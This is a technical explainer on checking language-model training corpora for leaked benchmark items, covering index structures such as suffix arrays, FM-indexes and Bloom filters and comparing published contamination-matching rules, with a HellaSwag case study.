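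If a filter keeps a fraction *r* of all documents in a corpus and a fraction *s* of those containing benchmark items, the items become *s/r* times as concentrated. A filter that keeps only the top 5% of documents, including all those with benchmark items, makes the items 20 times as concentrated. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens will then train on each leaked item about 20 times as often as it would have without the filter, even though the filter creates no new copies.

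Developers often filter less strictly than that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept 45% of their web tokens, which limits the increase to about 2.2 times if every page counts equally. Repeating the best pages raises that limit, and the Olmo 3 team repeated theirs up to seven times.

The twentyfold figure is also an upper estimate because Godey and colleagues tested only 35 items, each alone in a clean document, whereas a leaked item on the real web often sits among menus, advertisements and comments that may lower the page's score. They had found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in Olmo 2's training data but only 1% in Olmo 1's, and they ran the test to explain the difference. Olmo 2's data was filtered with the DCLM classifier and Olmo 1's with a different one, which is a plausible cause, but the two corpora differ in other ways too.

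Switching to a different classifier may mean that models learn less. In Godey and colleagues' comparison, the classifiers that ranked benchmark items highest also let models learn more from the same amount of data. Their own models wrote fluent text but scored poorly on benchmarks. The other classifiers' advantage could come partly from leaked items and partly from ordinary pages that teach the same skills, and the ranking test can't separate the two.

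This result is a reason not to dismiss a match in a raw crawl too quickly. DCLM-style filters tend to keep pages of questions with worked answers, so the filtered corpus is worth searching too.

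## Building an index that can search trillions of words

Finding out whether a corpus contains a particular question requires a search, because a profile of the corpus doesn't show this. Without an index, searching is slow. DCLM-baseline is 16.7 TB of text, so reading it once from disk at 1.2 GB per second takes nearly four hours.

The index designs below differ in disk use, speed, and whether they return whole documents, a count, or only a yes or no.

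### Inverted indexes

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents that contain it, usually with its positions in each document. To find "nine stone arches", the program fetches the lists for the three words, keeps the documents that are on every list, and checks the positions to see whether the words are next to each other in the right order. Searching for a rare name such as "Harle" takes very little work because its list is short, while a phrase made up of common words takes longer.

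Elazar and colleagues built WIMBD's search function on Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine of this type. Elasticsearch also handles Boolean queries, which combine strings with AND and OR, so an investigator can search for documents that contain both a question and its answer. By default, it converts words to lower case and ignores punctuation, so it can find a copy of a question with different capitals or a missing comma, which a search for the exact characters would miss.

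Searches are quick once the index exists. Checking the 500 test items of COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects, against C4 took 48 seconds and cost about 10 cents, not counting the servers that host the index. The main drawback is those servers, which Elazar and colleagues warn are expensive to keep running. They also warn that indexing a very large corpus can take a few days.

An inverted index can also rank documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words and not requiring an exact phrase. This is a common basis for fuzzy search, which helps when a copy has lost a word or gained a typo. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) offers both fuzzy and exact search over ROOTS, the 1.6 TB multilingual corpus used to train the BLOOM language model. At the time, ROOTS was the largest corpus that anyone could search in both ways.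 A fuzzy search returns a ranked list instead of a count, which is a disadvantage for a benchmark check because somebody has to read the list.

### Suffix arrays

A suffix array can find a string of any length without assembling it from separate words. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, and the array lists all positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes.

The standard toy example is `banana$`, where the dollar sign marks the end of the text and sorts before every letter. Positions start from 0.

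| Row | Start position | Suffix | Letter before the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | `$` | `a` |
| 1 | 5 | `a$` | `n` |
| 2 | 3 | `ana$` | `n` |
| 3 | 1 | `anana$` | `b` |
| 4 | 0 | `banana$` | `$` |
| 5 | 4 | `na$` | `a` |
| 6 | 2 | `nana$` | `a` |

The suffix array is the column of start positions: 6, 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. The index stores these numbers and the text itself. It doesn't store the suffixes, because the program can read each one from the text. (The last column becomes useful later, for the FM-index.)

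Suffixes that begin with "ana" are in neighbouring rows, so the program only has to find the first and last matches. It uses binary search, which halves the remaining rows at each step. To find the first match, it starts with the middle row, row 3. This row has `anana$`, which begins with "ana", so the first match is either this row or one above it. Row 1 has `a$`, which sorts before "ana", so the first match is below row 1. Row 2 has `ana$` and is therefore the first match. A similar search for the last match checks rows 3, 5 and 4 and finds that it is row 3. The count is two, and the array gives the start positions, 3 and 1.

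Because each step halves the entries left to search, the method is practical for huge texts. Finding each end of the range takes only about 39 steps in a text of 500 billion tokens.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied suffix arrays to training corpora to count n-grams of any length. The older method is to store a table with the count of every n-gram. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams alone would take 28 TB, and tables for longer n-grams would be larger. The suffix array for the same corpus takes about 10 TB and gives counts for every length.

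The infini-gram system first converts the text to tokens. Each token takes two bytes, which allows a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens, and each pointer in the suffix array takes five, for a total of seven bytes per token. A small extra file records where each document starts, so the program can find the document that contains a match. Another file holds details such as the document's web address.

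Everything stays on disk during a search, and counting how often a string appears in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A 1,000-token passage takes about as long as a two-token phrase, because fetching a page of data from disk takes far longer than comparing the text on it.

#### Combining strings

Infini-gram also supports AND and OR queries, so someone checking for benchmark data could search for a distinctive part of a question AND its answer. However, *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public search service, describes two restrictions on AND that can distort the result.

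The strings have to be within 100 tokens of each other by default, and this limit can be raised to at most 1,000. In the Pile's validation set, "natural language processing" occurs near "deep learning" six times with the limit at 100 and 14 times with the limit at 1,000. In a worksheet with its answer key at the end, a question and its answer could easily be more than 1,000 tokens apart.

The service also examines only a sample of the matches if a string occurs more than 50,000 times. infini-gram's *Python Package*, the guide to running the software locally, uses the words "this" and "that" as an example. The estimate is 982,128 joint occurrences at the default setting, but the count is 480,107 when the setting is high enough to include every match. Sampling can also produce a count of zero for two common words that do occur together, such as "birds" and "oil". An investigator should therefore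 make at least one of the strings long and rare, and check whether the service has marked the count as approximate.

#### Token boundaries

Because infini-gram compares tokens, it finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. A search for "a" counts the separate word, not the letter inside other words. Many tokenizers, including the Llama 2 tokenizer that most of these indexes use, encode a word differently after a space than at the start of a line. A search for "How many stone arches did Harle Bridge have" might therefore miss a worksheet where the question begins a new line. Leaving out the first word of the query avoids this problem.

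### The FM-index

The pointers in a suffix array take up more space than the text. The FM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced in 2000, leaves out most of the pointers and compresses the text. Biologists have long used it to search DNA sequences. Xu and colleagues built infini-gram mini on it, and their indexes are 44% of the size of the text.

#### Rearranging the text

The FM-index stores the text in a different order, the Burrows–Wheeler transform. This is the last column of the table above, the letter before each suffix, which reads `annb$aa` from top to bottom. (Nothing comes before the suffix at position 0, so that row gets the dollar sign.)

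The transform contains the same letters as the text, but identical letters tend to end up together. In English, for example, many of the suffixes that start with "he " follow a "t", so the transform has long runs of "t" there. These runs make the transform easy to compress. Xu and colleagues stored each eight-bit byte of web text in about 2.1 bits, roughly a quarter of its original size.

Searching with the transform requires a way back to the text, which a rule called last-to-first mapping provides. The first letters of the seven suffixes, from top to bottom, are `$aaabnn`. The first "n" in the transform is the same "n" of the text as the first "n" in this list, the second "n" in the transform is the same as the second in the list, and so on for every letter. This holds because the transform and the list both order the occurrences of each letter by the text that follows them.

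As a formula, if the transform has letter *c* in row *i*, then

LF(*i*) = C[*c*] + rank(*c*, *i*)

where C[*c*] is the number of letters in the whole text that sort before *c*, and rank(*c*, *i*) is the number of times *c* occurs in the transform above row *i*. The result is the row of the suffix that starts one position earlier in the text. For `banana$`, C is 0 for the dollar sign, 1 for "a", 4 for "b" and 5 for "n".

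#### Searching backwards

To count "ana", the program starts with all seven rows as its range and reads the query's letters from last to first. For each letter, it applies the formula to the start of the current range and to the row just after its end.

| Letter added | New start | New end (not included) | Remaining rows | Their suffixes begin with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 to 3 | `a` |
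| `n` | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 and 6 | `na` |
| `a` | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 and 3 | `ana` |

In the second step, for instance, the range runs from row 1 up to row 4. The transform has no "n" above row 1 and two above row 4, so the program adds 0 and 2 to C[`n`], which is 5, to get 5 and 7. The final range has the same two rows that binary search found, but the program didn't need to read the text or the suffix array. The index stores the transform in a tree structure that gives these counts quickly, so the program doesn't have to count letters from the top each time.

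#### Getting positions and documents back

The count is known, and to find the positions, an FM-index keeps a sample of the suffix array. Suppose it keeps every third row of the example, which gives position 6 for row 0, position 1 for row 3 and position 2 for row 6. The match in row 3 is therefore at position 1. Row 2 is not in the sample, so the program applies the formula once. Row 2 of the transform has the second "n", so LF(2) = 5 + 1 = 6. Row 6 has position 2 in the sample. The formula moved one character back in the text, so the match in row 2 starts at position 3.

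Infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd entry, so a typical match needs many such steps. A sparser sample would save more space but make this process slower. With almost no sample, the index would shrink to 0.26 times the size of the text.

The program can recover the text with the same formula. Starting from row 0 and moving one step at a time, it reads off "a", "n", "a", "n", "a", "b", which is "banana" backwards. To start in the middle of a corpus, it needs the row for a given position, so the index stores the row for every 64th position. The original text file is no longer needed, but the program has to rebuild every document one character at a time.

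### What the compression costs

Infini-gram mini is much slower than infini-gram, mainly because each step of a search reads from a different part of the disk. Counting a string takes one step per byte. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the Pile, counting a 100-byte string took 13 milliseconds with infini-gram and 0.7 seconds with infini-gram mini. For a 1,000-byte string, infini-gram mini took 4.8 seconds on the Pile and 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline.

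Those times are fine for a person who types in a few queries, but they add up in a full check. If an investigator splits each of 1,000 questions into 50 overlapping strings of 50 characters, the check requires 50,000 searches. Counting a string of that length took 1.7 seconds in DCLM-baseline, so running the searches one after another would take about 24 hours. At infini-gram's 20 milliseconds per search in RedPajama, they would take 17 minutes. Running searches in parallel helps, as long as the disk can read data fast enough.

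Documents are slow too. Infini-gram mini needs up to 4.5 seconds to return 3,000 characters, while infini-gram needs milliseconds.

The FM-index also has no practical way to search for two strings near each other. The program would have to convert every match of both strings from a row to a position before comparing them, and a common string has millions of matches. To find out whether a benchmark question appears with its answer, an investigator has to search for the question, retrieve the text around each match and look for the answer there. This is feasible for most questions because they have few matches.

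Infini-gram mini works on bytes rather than tokens, so a query can start and end anywhere, even in the middle of a word. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) reports that loading all the indexes the team has built takes only one processor and about 30 MB of memory. But queries are case-sensitive and have to match exactly, so a search misses a copy that has a curly apostrophe where the query has a straight one.

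### Splitting a corpus into shards

Because building a suffix array involves constantly jumping around the text, the text has to fit in memory. No ordinary machine can hold 17 TB in memory, so both systems split a large corpus into pieces, called shards, and index each one separately. A search runs on every shard and adds up the counts, which gives the same total as one large index would.

On a machine with 128 processor cores and 2 TiB of memory, an infini-gram mini shard can be as large as 700 GB and takes 12 to 19 hours to build. The FM-index is built from a suffix array, so it saves disk space only once it is finished. A shard of the Pile took 15.7 hours, while a slightly larger shard of DCLM-baseline took 12.1. Xu and colleagues say the Pile's suffix array took a long time to build because the Pile contains many duplicate documents.

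In the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report that indexing 83 TB of text (46 TB in an early version) took the equivalent of 99 days on one such machine. With 137 machines, one for each shard, it would take 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all the text in Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would need 1,500 shards and 1,200 machine-days. The index would be 0.44 times the size of the text, or roughly 440 TB.

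Keeping up with new crawls is a smaller job. Each monthly crawl from the first half of 2025 took 11 to 14 machine-days to index, so one machine could finish each crawl before the next one came out.

Shards also make an index easier to extend, because adding text to the corpus requires only a new shard. Liu and colleagues point out that subtracting the counts for part of a corpus from the counts for the whole gives the counts for the rest. A developer who has removed some documents could therefore index only those documents and subtract their counts, without rebuilding the main index.

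Sorting documents into shards by date makes it possible to count matches for each period without extra work. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes an infini-gram mini index of 1.36 billion news articles in 117 shards, each covering a single year. A search shows how often a phrase occurs in every year since 2016. Sorting by date would also show whether a benchmark question was on the web before the benchmark came out. According to the Graz page, the counts are of matches rather than articles, so an article that uses a phrase twice counts twice. This is true of infini-gram and infini-gram mini in general.

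### Bloom filters

Every index described so far contains the text or enough information to rebuild it. This is a problem for a developer who can't publish a corpus, perhaps for copyright reasons, but is willing to let others test it. A Bloom filter makes that possible because it records which strings a corpus contains without storing the strings.

The filter resembles the hash table that WIMBD uses to estimate how many different strings a corpus contains, except that each string marks several slots and not just one. To test a string, the program looks at that string's slots. If any of them is unmarked, the string was never added. If all of them are marked, the string is probably in the corpus, though collisions can produce a false hit. With *n* strings, *m* slots of one bit each and *k* hash functions to pick the slots, the probability of a false hit is about

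(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With the best choice of *k*, a 1% false-hit rate requires about 9.6 bits per string and a 0.1% rate requires about 14.4, however long the strings are.

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built such a filter for the Pile. To save space, they used a strided version, which stores only chunks taken at regular intervals, not every possible substring. With 50-character chunks laid end to end, for example, the Pile's 1.3 TB of text would produce 26 billion chunks. At a 1% false-hit rate, the filter would take about 31 GB, or 2.4% of the size of the text. A passage being tested may not line up with the stored chunks, so the program checks every 50-character window in it. Several hits at intervals of 50 characters suggest a longer match.

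Marone and Van Durme tested how well the filter separates text that is in the Pile from text that isn't. For text outside the Pile, they used paragraphs from New York Times articles of August 2023, which were too new to be in the corpus. They compared the filter with a full-text search engine like the ROOTS Search Tool. With passages of 200 characters, the search engine made no mistakes but took about 700 times as long. They conclude that a small filter is enough for this task, though a full index provides much more information.

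Many benchmark questions are shorter than that, and a strided filter works poorly on short strings. The invented question about Harle Bridge has 68 characters. A copy of it contains a complete 50-character chunk only if a chunk starts within its first 19 characters, which has a probability of 38%, so the filter would miss the other 62% of copies. A match is only certain to contain a full chunk if it is at least 99 characters long. False hits are also more common than the 1% rate suggests. The question has 19 windows to test, and the chance that at least one gives a false hit is about 17%. Smaller chunks and more bits reduce both problems but make the filter larger.

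A Bloom filter can't show which document produced a hit, so nobody can check whether the hit is a copy of the benchmark item or just a common phrase. It is best used as a first test for long passages, or when the corpus owner allows nothing else.

### Storage and speed compared

The suffix automaton takes up the most space of these structures. It is a network of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a symbol, in which every path from the starting state spells out a string that occurs in the text. A search follows one arrow for each symbol of the query, so the number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. In one pass over a document, the automaton can also find the longest match with the corpus that ends at each point. Merrill, Smith and Elazar used one in 2024 to measure how much of a model's output was new. According to Xu and colleagues' figures, it took up 29 times as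 much space as its 1.3 TB of text, or nearly 38 TB.

| Structure and system | Storage relative to the text | Most text indexed | Speed | Supported searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted index (WIMBD) | About 2× | 35 TB, according to Xu and colleagues | 48 seconds for 500 test items in C4 | Words, phrases, AND and OR |
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | 6× in theory, about 2.2× in practice | 4.6 trillion tokens, roughly 18 TB | Under 20 milliseconds per count in RedPajama | Counts, documents, AND and OR at short distances |
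| Suffix automaton (Merrill and colleagues) | 29× | 1.3 TB | Depends on the length of the query and not on the corpus | Counts, longest matches |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 0.44× | 83 TB in ten indexes | 0.1 to 25 seconds per count, up to 4.5 seconds per document | Counts, documents |
| Bloom filter (Data Portraits) | A few per cent | The Pile, 1.3 TB | About 700 times as fast as full-text search | Whether a string is probably present |

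The systems ran on different machines and corpora, so the speeds give only a rough comparison.

Xu and colleagues put the storage for a suffix array at 6 times the size of the text, which fits an array with a five-byte pointer for every byte of text, plus the text itself. Infini-gram needs less because it stores only one pointer per token, and a token averages nearly four bytes. The infini-gram guide lists a 33 TiB index for the DCLM text, about 2.2 times the 16.7 TB it covers. Infini-gram mini's index of the same text is 7.5 TB. This is a four- or fivefold saving in disk space, depending on whether the comparison includes document details such as web addresses. That is still large, though less than the twelvefold saving Liu reports.

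Which system to use depends mostly on the size of the corpus. Infini-gram suits a corpus of a few terabytes because it is faster and can search for a question together with its answer. Infini-gram mini makes more sense for whole web crawls, where a large index could be too expensive to store.

### Public indexes

Most people who want to check a benchmark don't need to build their own index, because both teams run free search services. As of June 2026, the infini-gram documentation listed 13 indexes. The largest contain about 4.6 trillion tokens each and cover the full training data of OLMo 2 models, including the later training stages. Others cover DCLM-baseline, Dolma 1.7 (an earlier Allen Institute corpus), RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

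On the same date, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* listed ten indexes: the seven Common Crawl releases from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline, and the training and validation sets of the Pile. Readers can infer little from a zero count in these indexes about a benchmark published after July 2025.

Neither service listed Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. An infini-gram index of its 5.93 trillion tokens would take up about 42 TB of disk space. An infini-gram mini index would take up around 10 TB, if Dolma 3's tokens are as long on average as those in DCLM-baseline.

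As of July 2026, the Graz news index could be searched only from the university's network while the team waited for clearance to open it to the public.

Neither infini-gram nor infini-gram mini guarantees constant availability, and the documentation for both recommends retrying failed requests. A failed request returns an error message instead of a count, which a careless script could record as zero and list the question as absent from the corpus. A search with a known result is a useful first test. The documentation gives 893,632 matches for "University of Washington" in the January 2025 crawl and 2,349,754 in RedPajama.

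The alternative is to download an index and run it locally. The infini-gram indexes of the Pile's validation set are free and take up less than 2.5 GiB each, which makes them good for practice. Larger ones cost about $0.09 per gigabyte to transfer, or roughly $250 for the Pile and more than $3,000 for DCLM. The local software has no fixed upper limits on distance or sampling in AND searches. Searching locally is also safer for an unpublished benchmark, because its questions don't have to be sent to somebody else's server.

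## Setting the rule for what counts as a match

An index gives the count for one string, but a benchmark item usually consists of several, and a copy on the web may differ from it by a comma or a word. Anyone running a check therefore has to decide which part of the item to search for, how long a shared run of text has to be, which differences to ignore, and how much of the item has to match. Developers have made these decisions so differently that the same item can count as contaminated under one team's rule and clean under another's.

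### Which part of the item to search for

Most checks search for the question. Xu and colleagues chose the question because it is usually long enough to identify the item, while the answer may be a single number. A search for "Seven" would find millions of pages unrelated to Harle Bridge. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 also left out the answers, and in some cases the multiple-choice options. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says these omissions may have led to more false positives.

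In reading comprehension benchmarks, the passage is usually much longer than the question, so it largely determines the result of a check that includes both. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) flagged more than 90% of the items in three such benchmarks (QuAC, SQuAD 2 and DROP). In every match they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. It is safer to search for passages and questions separately and report a rate for each.

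Including the answer options makes the search string longer and more distinctive, but copies often label or order the options differently. Xu and colleagues found an MMLU question on a web page with its options lettered A to D, whereas the benchmark numbers them 0 to 3. An exact search for the question with all its options would miss that copy. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, added only the correct option to the question, so an item gets a higher score if the corpus also contains the right answer.

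Elazar and colleagues counted a match only when all of an item's input fields appeared in the same document. If the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the document has to contain both sentences. They applied this rule only to the 82 datasets with at least two input fields. The rule doesn't require the answer to appear, and in a long document the fields could be far apart and unrelated. The team calls its rates an upper bound on exact-match contamination.

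### How long a shared run has to be

Teams measure the length of a match in words, tokens or characters, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Brown and colleagues put the average at about 0.7 words per token, which makes 8 tokens five or six words and 13 words about 19 tokens. Fifty characters are about eight words.

Matching short runs of tokens catches slightly altered copies that longer runs miss. Singh and colleagues tried runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens on the training data of Llama 1. In PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, 68% of items shared at least one 8-token run with the corpus, but only 34% shared a 10-token run. The largest Llama 1 model seemed to benefit from the overlap in the items found only with 8-token runs, so the team concluded that the longer runs had missed real overlap. They found much the same for nearly all of their 13 benchmarks.

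The argument for longer runs is that short ones often match by coincidence. Singh and colleagues give the example of "a mosaic with chips of", a fragment from a maths problem that matches without revealing anything. *Latxa* (2024), a report on a Basque language model, notes that short runs tend to consist of common word combinations. For this reason, Brown and colleagues set a minimum of 8 words for ordinary benchmarks. They used two-word runs for puzzles in which the model unscrambles or reverses a word, but many of those matches were trivial, such as "kayak = kayak", where reversing the word doesn't change it.

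Item length also limits the choice of run length, because a ten-word question can't contain a 13-word run. Brown and colleagues set the run length for each benchmark at the 5th percentile of its item lengths, so that about 95% of items were long enough to match, and then kept it between 8 and 13 words. The Latxa team instead measured overlap at the quartiles of each benchmark's item lengths, leaving out items that were too short. Overlap mostly fell to nearly zero after the first quartile, but for QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences, it remained substantial at greater lengths, where matches are much less likely to be coincidence.

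Some teams also consider how often a run occurs. When cleaning GPT-3's data, Brown and colleagues ignored any 13-word run found in more than ten training documents, because most of these runs were well-known phrases or legal boilerplate. However, this rule would also exempt a test question copied to eleven quiz sites. Singh and colleagues tested the opposite restriction, counting a run only if it occurred at least 5, 10, 20 or 100 times. This missed items on which models seemed to have benefited from a single occurrence.

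### Normalising the text

Before the program compares two texts, normalisation removes differences that shouldn't matter. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues converted the text to lower case and deleted punctuation. For GPT-4, OpenAI kept only letters and digits, so a line break or an extra comma could not prevent a match. Xu and colleagues did not normalise the text because their search tool, infini-gram mini, finds only exact matches.

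Too much normalisation creates false matches. In one of GPT-3's tests, the model must recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Because the overlap check ignored punctuation, it reduced such strings to ordinary words and flagged 86% of the items. This also happens in mathematics and code, where symbols carry much of the meaning. GPT-4's rule turns both "12 + 7" and "12 − 7" into "127".

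For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta instead left the text as it was and allowed up to four tokens to differ within a match. This tolerates replaced words but not added or missing ones, which shift everything after them out of line. Singh and colleagues found that allowing five differing tokens rather than none barely changed the ranking of items by overlap (the rank correlation was at least 0.978 for every benchmark).

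### From matches to a score

A program that has found the matching runs in an item can turn them into a score in several ways. The simplest is to call the item dirty if there is any match at all. The other common methods calculate a share:

- **n-gram share:** the number of the item's n-grams found in the corpus, divided by the number of n-grams in the item
- **token share:** the number of tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram, divided by the number of tokens in the item
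- **longest match:** the number of tokens in the longest matching run, divided by the number of tokens in the item

Singh and colleagues introduced the longest-match score so that fragments from unrelated documents don't add up to a high total. When 90% of an item's tokens match the corpus, the matches may come from one document that contains nearly the whole item, or from ten documents that each contain a common phrase.

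The share can also be measured over the training document instead of the test item. When Liu and colleagues removed the Pile's evaluation texts from RedPajama and the Pile's training data, they discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams were in the evaluation set. This rule catches a file made up of evaluation text, but it would keep a long research paper that quotes one test question in full.

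### The main published rules

The GPT-3 team used two rules, one for cleaning the training data and the other for measuring the overlap that remained. The cleaning program searched for 13-word runs that the training data shared with any test or development set. It cut out each run and a 200-character window around it, splitting the document into pieces. It then discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters and any document split into more than ten pieces. An earlier version removed a document after a single match, but the team dropped that rule because one line quoted in a Wikipedia-based benchmark could lead to the removal of a whole book.

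The cleaning program had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books. Brown and colleagues discovered this when they later measured overlap, but by then retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. The Children's Book Test and four benchmarks made from Wikipedia text were almost entirely in the training data, so they reported no GPT-3 results for them. Developers may say they decontaminated their data, but only a second check shows whether the program worked.

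To measure overlap, the GPT-3 team counted an item as dirty if it shared at least one run of the chosen length (8 to 13 words for ordinary benchmarks) with any document in the corpus. The team searched the full corpus, but GPT-3 trained on only 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents, so some dirty items may match only documents that the model never trained on.

Later developers mostly chose other rules:

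- **PaLM**, a Google model, used the n-gram share. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), an item was contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams were in the training data.
- **GPT-4:** OpenAI picked three random 50-character strings from each item, or the whole item if it was shorter. One match was enough.
- **Llama 2:** Meta used the token share and counted a token if it was in a matching run of more than 10 tokens. The four permitted differences could not be among the first 10 tokens or at the end. An item was clean below 20% and dirty from 80%.
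- **Llama 3:** Meta again used the token share but with runs of 8 tokens, and set a separate threshold for each benchmark. It chose the threshold at which the overlap appeared to raise scores the most.
- **WIMBD:** Elazar and colleagues required every input field to be in one document.
- **Infini-gram mini:** Xu and colleagues took every 50-character window that starts at the beginning of a word and calculated the share of windows that occur in the corpus.

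GPT-4's rule depends partly on luck. If a fraction *f* of an item's possible 50-character strings is in the corpus, the chance that at least one of the three is a match is

1 − (1 − *f*)³

If half of an item's strings are in the corpus, the chance of a match is 87.5%, so a second run with different random strings could give a different result.

Xu and colleagues write their score as

η = (number of windows with a count above zero) / (number of windows)

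They call an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or above. The dirty rate is the percentage of dirty items. The thresholds are the same as Llama 2's but apply to windows instead of tokens, so a copy with small changes is much less likely to reach them.

### What one changed word does

Suppose a question has 300 characters and every word takes up six of them, including the space after it. The first 50-character window starts at position 0, the next at position 6, and so on. The last one has to start no later than position 250 to fit, so there are 42 windows.

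If the corpus contains an identical copy, all 42 windows match and η is 100%. If the only copy has a different word in the middle, nine windows no longer match, because each 50-character window covers eight words and the first two letters of a ninth. This lowers η to 33/42, or 79%, and the item goes from dirty to suspicious, although 49 of its 50 words are in the corpus in the right order.

A question of 120 characters has 20 words but only 12 windows. One changed word in the middle still breaks nine of them, leaving three and reducing η to 25%. If the ninth and twelfth words have both changed, no window matches and the item counts as clean, even though the other 18 words are the same. In the longer question, at least four words would have to change to bring η below 20%.

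The position of the change also affects the score. Changing the first word breaks only one window, so the longer question would still score 98%. With words of this length, a question needs at least 314 characters to remain dirty after one change in the middle.

The short question about Harle Bridge has only four windows, and all four contain the words "arches did Harle Bridge have after", so a web page with "does" in place of "did" would give an η of zero.

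Other rules give very different results for the same two copies. The table assumes that each word is one token, that the middle word (the 26th of 50 or the 11th of 20) is completely different, and that nothing else in the corpus matches.

| Rule | 300-character question | 120-character question |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | Dirty | Clean |
| 70% of 8-grams (PaLM) | 81%, contaminated | 38%, clean |
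| Any of three random 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 98% chance of a match | 6% chance of a match |
| Token share, runs of more than 10 tokens (Llama 2) | At least 98%, dirty | At least 95%, dirty |
| Token share, runs of 8 tokens (Llama 3) | 98% | 95% |
| Every input field in full (WIMBD) | No match | No match |
| Share of 50-character windows (infini-gram mini) | 79%, suspicious | 25%, suspicious |

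When one word differs, the token share hardly changes because only that token fails to match, as long as the runs on either side of it are long enough. With an n-gram or window share, every n-gram or window that contains the word fails to match. This lowers the share most for short questions, since a single window covers a large part of the text.

### HellaSwag at 85% and at zero

Published contamination rates for the same benchmark can differ widely. Meta reported that 85% of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text, was contaminated for Llama 3. Xu and colleagues' public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists a dirty rate of 0.0% for HellaSwag in seven corpora and 0.1% in the eighth, a crawl from June 2025.

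| Check | Corpus | What counts | Share of HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3's training data | Any shared run of 13 words | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2's training data | At least 80% of tokens in long runs | About 8% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3's training data | Token share above a threshold chosen for HellaSwag | 85% |
| Infini-gram mini | DCLM-baseline | η of at least 80% | 0% |
| Infini-gram mini | DCLM-baseline | η of at least 20% | 34% |

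The Llama 2 figure is based on 848 dirty items out of 10,042, assuming that Meta used the same items as the GPT-3 team. Meta used a setting of 40, apparently the minimum run length in tokens, which is far stricter than Llama 3's 8.

The last two rows show how much the threshold matters. Xu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 HellaSwag items against DCLM-baseline and found 341 suspicious and none dirty. If they had counted everything from 20% upwards, the same search would have given a rate of 34%. Meta didn't publish its threshold for Llama 3, but it was probably closer to 20% than to the cutoff for dirty items. Meta largely followed the recommendations of Singh and colleagues, whose best thresholds for HellaSwag were between 17% and 26%. It therefore makes more sense to compare the 85% with 34% than with zero.

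Differences in method could explain much of the remaining gap. A run of 8 tokens is about two thirds as long as a 50-character window, so it matches more often by coincidence. Meta may also have added the correct ending to the text, as Singh and colleagues did, while Xu and colleagues left the answers out.

HellaSwag's format probably also contributes. Many of its items come from wikiHow articles and contain bracketed tags, such as "title" and "step", that the original pages don't have. A 50-character window that includes one of these tags can't match the article. An 8-token run fits more easily between two tags, so the tokens on both sides of a tag can still count. This would also explain why so many items are partly in DCLM-baseline but none is almost completely there.

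The corpora also differ, and nobody outside Meta can measure how much that matters because Llama 3's training data are private. The effect could be large, since Xu and colleagues used the same rule and found 341 suspicious HellaSwag items in DCLM-baseline but only 36 in a January 2025 crawl and 27 in the Pile. Part of the 85% may therefore be due to Llama 3's corpus containing more of the source articles.

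The two published rates measure different kinds of overlap. The bulletin shows that almost no HellaSwag items appear nearly word for word in those corpora. Meta's figure shows that most items share short runs of text with Llama 3's training data, which can be true even if no single document contains a complete item.

### Why no single threshold suits every benchmark

In Singh and colleagues' study, the best threshold varied mostly by benchmark, from 4–6% for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, to 35–40% for Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. Thresholds for the same benchmark were usually similar across models.

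Item length is one likely reason. A single matching run of 8 tokens makes up 40% of a 20-token question but only 4% of a 200-token item. Any threshold up to 40% therefore has the same effect on the short question as counting every match. A 20% threshold requires at least 40 matching tokens in the long item, so it could miss a shorter phrase that indicates contamination.

Benchmarks also differ in how much standard wording they contain. Maths problems share many harmless phrases with ordinary text, so a low threshold flags items even when the corpus contains nothing that would help a model answer them. Meta found so much 8-token overlap for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP that it could not estimate an effect on scores even at higher thresholds. It concluded that these benchmarks may need a different method.

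A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect on how many documents are flagged. Jiang and colleagues applied a version of Llama 2's rule that used 6-token runs to training documents. In one comparison, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% reduced the share of flagged documents from 76% to 43%.

Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by its apparent effect on benchmark scores, which requires a model trained on the corpus. Someone who has only the corpus can instead read a sample of items at several levels of overlap and see where the matches start to reveal the question or the answer. If the program saves each item's overlap score and not just its label, they can do this without repeating the searches. Publishing the overlap scores, or at least the match rates at several thresholds, also lets readers apply a different threshold and compare the result with other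 checks.

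## Running the check on open corpora: what has been found

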